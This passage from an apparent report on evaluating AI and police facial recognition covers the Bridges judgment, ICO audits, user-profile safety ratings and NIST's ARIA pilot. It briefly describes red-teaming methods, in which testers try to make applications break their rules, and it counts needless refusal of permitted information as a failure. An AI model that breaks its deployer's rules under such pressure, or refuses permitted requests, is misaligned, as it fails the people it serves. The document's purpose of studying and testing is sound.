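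The totals make the result look clearer than it is. A zero can mean that a safeguard is missing, that it is incomplete or that the force has not published it. South Wales Police tested the phone software and found no evidence of bias, but scored 0 out of 2 for fairness because it had not published who was in the test data. Each question also carries the same weight, so publishing a contract counts as much as proving that facial recognition is necessary. Radiya-Dixit acknowledges both weaknesses. A third weakness is that some of the questions come from the court judgment against South Wales Police, so the low score for the deployments in that case does not independently confirm that they were unlawful.

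ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* prints the forces' replies, in which neither force disputed a particular score. The Metropolitan Police said it would have welcomed a chance to speak to the researchers and share its latest data, and that it had used the trials to learn before launching the technology in January 2020. South Wales Police said the court challenge had helped it ensure that its use of the technology was "responsible, proportionate and fair".

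The London force had a point about being consulted. Using only public information tests how open a force is, but the auditor can't correct mistakes that an insider would notice. She could send the force her draft answers and publish its corrections beside them, while still scoring only what was public before she asked. She should also record "no", "partly" and "not published" as separate answers. With these changes, the method would suit other systems. For Office A, the hypothetical benefits office, the auditor could replace a question about watchlists with one about whose claims the tool scores.

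Radiya-Dixit says that a good score would not justify using facial recognition, and supports banning police from using it in public spaces. The low scores alone do not justify a ban, because a force could turn many of the zeros into ones by publishing more and consulting people. The case for a ban depends more on the argument that even accurate software threatens privacy and protest. In a response to a government consultation, Gikay (2026) objects that restrictive proposals would have prevented police from learning to use the technology safely, and points to more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a year and two independent tests for bias. Gikay's argument supports carefully controlled trials, but the public learned very little from the early London trials, whose bias results were not published.

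### A workshop on what to evaluate

In October 2023 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Metropolitan Police held a workshop on how to evaluate police facial recognition. According to Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, participants heard the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the force's software, then asked about things the laboratory had not tested: whether an officer would feel confident enough to reject an alert, and whom police put on watchlists. They concluded that neither a technical nor a purely legal evaluation can settle whether a use is proportionate.

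British courts assess proportionality with four questions, which the workshop considered. The second column suggests evidence that an auditor could collect for each.

| Legal question | Evidence from actual use |
|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? | The offences for which people are on the watchlist |
| Does the measure serve that aim? | How often police find the people they set out to find |
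| Would something less intrusive work? | How many of the same people officers find by visiting known addresses |
| Is the balance between individuals and the community fair? | The number of people scanned and wrongly stopped in each group, compared with arrests for serious offences |

One suggestion at the workshop was that police should list every way the technology could be misused, how severe each misuse would be and the safeguard against it, instead of explaining the technology's benefits again. An auditor could review this list each year and add misuses that nobody had predicted. The workshop was only a discussion, and the police force being evaluated co-hosted it, so the workshop is better evidence of which questions matter than of how well the force answers them.

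### Evidence that appears only after launch

Some evidence emerges only after a system has been in use for a while. Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, such as the humiliation of being stopped. Appeals and overturned decisions identify particular errors and show how long they took to correct. Incident reports can alert one deployer to a fault that another has already found, but public collections rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, for instance, files PCMag's *UK Police Use of Facial Recognition Fails* (2022) under an incident about false matches at a Champions League football final, but a false match that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear there.

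Changes in use are easy to miss because each decision may seem minor. Participants in the workshop recalled that police first used number-plate cameras against IRA terrorism, and now use them on everyone. In November 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on London's streets. Using the technology can also change what else officers do. Radiya-Dixit notes that officers at some facial recognition deployments have asked people for proof of their immigration status. An auditor should compare current uses with the ones the deployer originally tested and discussed with the public, and treat any added use as a new deployment that needs its own evaluation.

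People with the least power are likely to be underrepresented in complaints and appeals because they face more obstacles. They must learn that a system was involved, find out how to object, have the time and language to do so, and believe that objecting is safe. Radiya-Dixit found that none of the three trials had documents that were fully accessible to disabled people and available in immigrants' languages. Someone who has seen officers ask for immigration papers beside a camera van also has reason not to complain at a police station.

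Office A's letters are in English only, so its appeals could mislead an auditor. Suppose that 300 of the 450 honest people it wrongly flags read English easily and 150 do not. If 20 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second appeal, the office receives 60 appeals from the first and 6 from the second. An auditor who relied on appeals could conclude that the office wrongly flags ten times as many people who read English easily as people who do not, although the real ratio is two to one. Improving the letter could also increase appeals without any change in the number of mistakes, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the tool had got worse.

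The auditor can correct for this by having an independent caseworker review a random sample of flagged cases in which nobody appealed. She should sample each group separately and ask advice centres about people who gave up. If the caseworker finds many mistakes, the office should contact everyone in a similar position without waiting for them to appeal.

### A duty to find out: the Bridges judgment

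People who suspect discrimination can rarely prove it, because the deployer holds the data. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) argue in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* that courts in several countries are therefore placing the burden of testing on governments. Their main example is a case that civil liberties campaigner Edward Bridges brought against South Wales Police.

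The force had used live facial recognition at about 50 deployments and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. Bridges had been near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street in Cardiff and once at a defence exhibition, and was not on a watchlist. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, part of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court rejected his claim because nothing specific suggested that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, holding that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was.

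The police offered three defences, and all of them failed:

- **Officers checked every match.** The court replied that a human check does not tell the force whether its software discriminates, and that people make mistakes too.
- **The force had analysed its own alerts.** It had looked at false alerts as a share of all alerts, without the number of people scanned in each group, and the officer responsible was not a technical expert.
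- **The manufacturer said its training data were balanced.** It withheld the details as commercially confidential, and the court held that the force could not hand its duty to a supplier.

The second defence contains a mistake that an auditor could easily repeat. The force saw no racial bias because 98.5 per cent of false alerts were for people it classed as "white north European", but it did not know what share of the people who walked past were white. If 97 per cent were white, everyone else set off false alerts about half as often as white people did. If 99.5 per cent were white, everyone else set off false alerts three times as often. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because the system deleted the images of people who did not match, so the force needed a separate test with volunteers.

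The press summary of the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) adds that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force broke the law because it had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that it was not. Bridges won on two other grounds. The rules left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists, and the force wrongly assumed in its data protection assessment that the system did not infringe the right to privacy. He lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

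The duty continues after a system is launched. According to the Law Gazette, the court found that the force had failed to comply before the two deployments, during them and "on an ongoing basis". But Goudie (2020) points out in *PSED* that the duty concerns how an authority decides, not the outcome. A force could find a gap between groups, consider it seriously and carry on without breaching the duty, although the Equality Act separately prohibits discrimination. The police chiefs who raised the threshold for national database searches and lowered it again a month later had been told of the bias, so a duty to find out would not have been enough to protect the people wrongly matched.

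Canada's Supreme Court had taken a similar approach when Jeffrey Ewert challenged psychological tests. He had to show only "some reason" to doubt their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners, and long-standing concerns about cultural bias were enough. A court in The Hague considered SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting benefits fraud. The government refused to disclose how the system worked, so the judges could not tell whether it discriminated. They counted that uncertainty against the government and found that SyRI violated the right to private life.

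These rulings help people who cannot inspect a system, but somebody still has to bring the case. The campaign group Liberty supported Bridges, and a United Nations expert on poverty supported the SyRI claimants. Maxwell and Tomlinson also note that experts already knew facial recognition could be biased, and that courts might demand less testing of a new kind of system with no known record of bias. That would be perverse, because deployers know least about new systems.

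A court can also approve a policy without establishing that officers follow it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports a ruling that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards. An auditor could check each safeguard against a sample of deployments.

### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has begun to make such checks. Its first audit covered the South Wales and Gwent police forces. Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that in August 2025 the ICO found "a high level of assurance" in their processes and procedures. The audit examined live and retrospective facial recognition, so it offers little reassurance about the phone scans in South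 Wales that year, in which ethnic minority people were heavily overrepresented.

The results from all five forces it audited, published in August 2026, were mixed. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the areas that needed work: senior oversight and training, staff's understanding of their roles, records of how police use and share personal information, the sources and storage of images, and checks on accuracy and bias. Some forces evidently still had work to do on the checks that the Bridges judgment had required six years earlier.

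The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Some concerned good practice rather than breaches of the law. Acceptance does not prove that the forces changed what they do. A second audit could establish whether they did, for instance by checking whether officers had deleted the images they should not have kept, which police inspectors were still finding in November.

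The need for audits is also growing. An ICO official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* said more forces were introducing live facial recognition without any experience of using it in public. In March the ICO had called on every force to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those that arise from who is on the watchlist. Such testing covers more of how the system is used than a test of face matching does.

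### The watchdog that Britain plans

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog, a binding code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people may be present. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, and that the law will also cover other public bodies.

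An injunction would affect what officers do, which a recommendation may not. But the watchdog would need evidence about how the system is used, and the announcement shows how easily a deployer's account can leave out the people harmed. It reports 173 arrests in a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime from the year before, but gives no comparison area and no figures for people wrongly stopped. It also says that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, of whom they arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 may have done nothing wrong that day. Checking on registered offenders is a different purpose from finding wanted people, though supporters can reasonably argue that it protects the public. The announcement does not explain whether the new law would allow it.

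William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He had seen practice differ between police forces at recent deployments. A national code could reduce those differences, but only if somebody attends deployments to check. The details are due in the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

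Outside auditors will also need information they can get without going to court. The government plans a public register of police AI and of forces' checks on its reliability. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* found in June 2026 that no further details had appeared. It also warns that the EU's equivalent exempts systems for policing, migration and border control from many transparency requirements. These exemptions withhold information in areas where a wrong decision can take away someone's liberty or their right to stay in a country. A useful British register would list each system's current uses, the date and results of its last test for bias, and the number of people stopped or investigated in each group.

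## Evaluating general-purpose models whose uses are not known in advance

The developer of a large language model cannot list everything people will do with it. One person asks it to explain a hospital letter, another asks whether to take out a loan, and companies build it into products the developer has never seen. An evaluator of Office A's fraud tool could begin by finding out who sees a flag and what happens next, but before a general-purpose model is released, nobody can fully know who will see its output or what will happen as a result.

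### Dividing the duties

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues ask which fairness duties are feasible when fairness depends on a context that nobody knows yet. They divide the duties between deployers and providers. A provider makes a general-purpose model available to others and is often the developer, but can also be a platform that distributes other people's models.

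They do not ask providers to remove all bias, because a change that helps in one use can cause harm in another. For example, some old American property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in the property. A language model can help find these clauses, but perhaps not if its developer has trained it never to produce racist language. Providers should still correct obvious faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive.

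Raman and colleagues also want providers to pay for research into which biases survive when a deployer trains a model further on its own data, and to disclose who uses the model and for what. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, one flaw could lead all of them to reject the same person. An auditor who examines one employer would see one rejection, and could look for the wider pattern only if she knew which other employers used the model.

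Because deployers are closer to the users, Raman and colleagues want them to disclose what people use the product for, how it stores and uses past conversations, and, with privacy safeguards, which social groups its users belong to. Deployers should also evaluate the product in several ways, since each method misses something. The table lists the eight kinds of evaluation that Raman and colleagues distinguish.

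| Data and evaluator | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, insiders | Benchmarks | Simulations |
| Artificial data, outsiders | Rewards for finding faults | Public red teaming |
| Real data, insiders | Tests on historical data | Comparing two versions on different users |
| Real data, outsiders | Compliance audit | Incident reports |

Incident reports miss harms that no single user notices, such as when a model rarely includes a group in its stories. An audit of ordinary conversations could find this.

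These duties are to collect information, not to achieve a result, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. A provider could fulfil them all and still sell a model that harms people. A rule about results needs a known use, so a regulator can set limits for an office once it has chosen a use for the model. When people use a chatbot directly from its developer, as many do, the developer is also the deployer and has both sets of duties.

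### Testing with user profiles

People who use a chatbot directly often ask for personal advice. If someone asks how to lose weight and the chatbot suggests skipping breakfast, the advice is harmless for most people but could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance, and used language models to pick out requests for advice and turn them into general questions. They chose six questions on each of eight themes, including debt and home ownership. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions, none of which mentioned the user's circumstances.

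To create the user profiles, the researchers recruited people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, such as income and debts. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level and theme, 72 in all.

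Another language model, OpenAI's o3, acted as the judge and rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers first for a generic user and then with a user profile, so only the judge's information about the user changed.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
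|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance questions | About 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

As with error rates, an average would hide the gap. If 10 per cent of users are highly vulnerable and get a rating of 3, while the rest get 5.5, the average is 5.25. That is higher than the rating without any profile, so the model would look safer.

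Real users may mention their circumstances, which could help the model give better advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about one point lower than the rating the judge gave without the profile. The results did not differ significantly between the professionals' and users' rankings, probably because the rankings were so similar. On health questions, the two lists of five facts shared an average of 4.5.

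The main weakness is that no doctors or financial advisers checked the judge's ratings. Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge rated every answer, and it would produce this pattern if it marked answers down whenever a profile mentioned poverty or illness. An evaluator could test for this by adding an irrelevant hardship to the profile, such as debt when the question is about a sprained ankle, and checking whether the rating still falls. Until then, the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is plausible because some advice that is safe for most people is dangerous for a few.

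Simulated users also differ from real ones, who may misunderstand the advice, ignore it or ask a second question. The study covered only single questions and answers, and it left out the memory features that let a chatbot use facts from earlier conversations. A better test would let the conversation continue and record whether the chatbot asks about medicines before it suggests skipping meals.

Profiles still have one advantage over volunteers, since bad advice cannot hurt them. An evaluator can use a profile to test what a chatbot tells a suicidal user, but asking a suicidal person to test the chatbot would be wrong.

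### Who decides what counts as harm

Evaluators also use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for this purpose. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers. The interviewees tended to assess risks for people in general and rarely considered particular groups, such as children or older adults.

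The interviewees' personal judgements shaped the tests. One mostly chose prompts about illegal activities because these seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a test about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Somebody has to make such choices, but ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections, and people who do so often adopt the original creators' idea of harm.

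A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. One interviewee asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English, the model answered harshly that it would inevitably ruin their vision, but in Chinese it told them not to worry. An evaluator who tested only in English would not have found the falsely reassuring answer.

Only three of the interviewees worked in industry, so the study may not describe how large developers test their own models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend starting from the needs of a particular community, defining the risks with experts in the relevant field, and judging whole conversations. For example, a red team could base its tests on teenagers' real reasons for talking to a chatbot and look for where a harmless conversation turns into emotional pressure.

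### Labels from disability communities

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, show how a test can use a community's own idea of harm. They studied pictures that image generators make of blind people and people with dwarfism. The work had four steps:

1. **Writing prompts.** Members of each community had written 400 prompts describing how they wanted to be shown in everyday activities. Three image generators each made one picture per prompt, which gave 1,200 pictures for each community.
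2. **Setting guidelines.** Disability experts, who were researchers with long-standing ties to the communities, tried out several generators and noted recurring faults. They defined six harms for each community, such as showing blind people with inappropriate eye coverings, or adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.
3. **Checking the guidelines.** Two disability organisations reviewed and refined them.
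4. **Labelling.** Five experts marked every harm they saw in the pictures.

Existing safety filters had classified all 2,400 pictures as safe, but the experts found at least one harm in 32.2 per cent of the pictures made from blind people's prompts and 37.5 per cent of those made from the prompts of people with dwarfism. The second figure is more certain because the experts agreed more closely about dwarfism. On a sample of 100 pictures, their agreement was 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. After that check, only one expert labelled each picture.

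Xu and colleagues involved community members only in validating the guidelines, not in labelling the pictures, because looking at many degrading pictures of people like oneself can be distressing, and participants may feel exploited. This is a good reason, but it means that the percentages reflect the experts' judgement. Even when three experts agree, blind people might apply the guidelines differently. An evaluator could pay volunteers to describe and label a small sample, let them stop at any time, and compare their labels with the experts'.

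Written guidelines alone did not make automatic filters work. Xu and colleagues gave them to 15 models and scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful pictures a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right. Only one model beat random guessing for blindness, and two did for dwarfism. With labelled examples or a list of yes-or-no questions, the best scores rose to 0.50 and 0.78. None of the models tested was newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better.

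A score of 0.50 would still cause problems. Suppose a filter catches half of the harmful pictures, and half of the pictures it blocks are harmful. Of 1,000 pictures of blind people, about 322 are harmful. The filter blocks 161 of these and misses the other 161, but it also blocks 161 acceptable pictures. Blind people could then find it harder than others to get any picture of themselves.

Members of a community may also disagree. An actor with dwarfism who wants a poster for a fantasy play could reasonably object to a filter that blocks fantasy characters. The label made sense in the study because the prompts described everyday life, but it would be wrong for this request. Xu and colleagues leave open who should have authority to change the guidelines. Until that is settled, a developer could use the guidelines to measure and improve its image generator without automatically blocking pictures.

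### Watching people use a model

Profiles and red teams can show what a model might do, but not how often ordinary users have problems with it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for field testing, in which researchers observe people using an AI system under partly controlled conditions. These tests can show what people do with an output and how their behaviour changes.

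Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests in which hundreds or even thousands of people use a system in a protected test environment. Participants would return over days or weeks, because people adapt to a tool. Researchers would assign conditions at random, collect logs and questionnaires, and follow the rules for research on human subjects. Field testing complements red teaming because it can show whether a fault found by a red team also affects people who are not looking for it.

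Field tests are slow and expensive, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for testing longer-term effects. Even results from thousands of people do not automatically show effects on a whole society. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no field test. Schwartz was also first author of *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), the plan for an American programme that has tried the method.

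### The ARIA pilot

NIST, the US standards agency, launched ARIA in May 2024. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without giving away the plot.

The programme uses three kinds of test. In model testing, the application answers a fixed list of prompts, such as how a route to Baltimore changes if one traveller uses a wheelchair. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task, such as planning their own trip. Refusing to give permitted information also counts as breaking the rules, so an application cannot do well by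 refusing everything.

Specialists then annotated 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The table gives three examples. The scores can be compared only within a row, because each row is a different application and task.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
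|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. This may be because several fixed prompts concerned people with particular needs, such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease. If few field testers had such needs, the field test would have missed much of the risk to people who do. A field test therefore needs to recruit enough people from the groups most at risk, or use fixed prompts to cover them.

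Users and specialist annotators also judged the same application differently. In the field tests, users gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03 and annotators gave it 3.56, with higher scores meaning more risk. For the television application, users gave the higher score, 5.00 to the annotators' 3.58. Users may not notice an error in advice they can't check, and annotators may not know what annoyed or misled a user, so an evaluator needs judgments from both groups.

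NIST's tasks used plot twists as a proxy for private or dangerous information, and dietary needs as a proxy for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Using proxies kept the testers safe, but an application that accommodates a nut allergy may still treat ethnic groups differently. The pilot shows that the three kinds of test can be used together, but it provides little evidence of how much harm language models do to any group.

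ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so a vendor cannot claim to have passed it. NIST has since moved towards helping others run their own tests. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) set out a draft four-stage method for organisations to design tests that suit their own needs, with comments open until October. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. This approach makes sense because a central agency cannot study every deployment, but it leaves deployers to bear the costs. The shared testing centres that Schwartz and colleagues propose could help small organisations with these costs.

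### New versions and missing data

Developers release new models so often that by the time researchers publish a field test, hardly anyone may still use the version they tested. As with language models in hospital triage, results from an old version are not evidence about a new one. Evaluators can, however, reuse the same questions and profiles to test each new model within days, and save field tests for larger changes, such as a new memory feature. They should keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones.

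Labelling guidelines need updating too, since a new image generator may stop making one mistake and start making another. When Xu and colleagues added a harm to the guidelines or removed one, small filters they had trained on the old version also changed how well they detected the other harms, by roughly 15 to 30 per cent on average. A developer therefore has to retest the whole filter after even a small change.

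Outsiders also lack data on how people use these models. Raman and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of how its chatbot responds to users from different backgrounds, which was possible only with the company's internal data. Independent researchers may also lose access to a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a red teamer whose laboratory was blocked by OpenAI because the research involved generating harmful content.

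Users can donate their conversations, but volunteers may not be typical users. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online services, and Kempermann and colleagues argued in 2025 that ChatGPT could soon come under these rules. Access would have to protect users' privacy, since conversations about debt or illness can identify people even without their names.

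Even a developer with access to every conversation cannot see what happens afterwards. It may see that a chatbot told someone to ignore a letter, but not that she then lost her benefits.

### Before release and in use

Suppose Office A wants a chatbot built on a general-purpose model to answer claimants' questions. The table divides the work between the model's provider and the office.

| Question | What the provider can establish before release | What only the office can establish |
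|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot understand people? | Whether the model's accuracy falls when the same question is in another language or dialect | Whether it understands claimants' own messages and photographs of the office's letters |
| Is the advice safe? | Whether the model asks about important circumstances, using profiles | Whether claimants who followed the advice missed a deadline or lost money |
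| Can people make it break its rules? | Which kinds of attack succeed | How often ordinary claimants run into the same faults |
| Does it treat groups equally? | Whether the answer changes when only the user's name or background does | Which groups use it, which give up and which get the benefits they are owed |

Not knowing about Office A does not excuse a provider for doing none of the work in the middle column. The provider can foresee that people will speak different languages and that some will have disabilities or money problems, even when it cannot foresee the particular use. The office cannot rely on the provider's results to show that the advice fits the office's own rules and claimants.

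The office's contract should require the provider to supply its test results for each language, warn the office before changing the model, and keep the old version running until the office has repeated its tests. It should also require the office to report faults to the provider without passing on claimants' personal details. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the office should choose another product or prevent the chatbot from answering questions where a wrong answer could cost someone their income.
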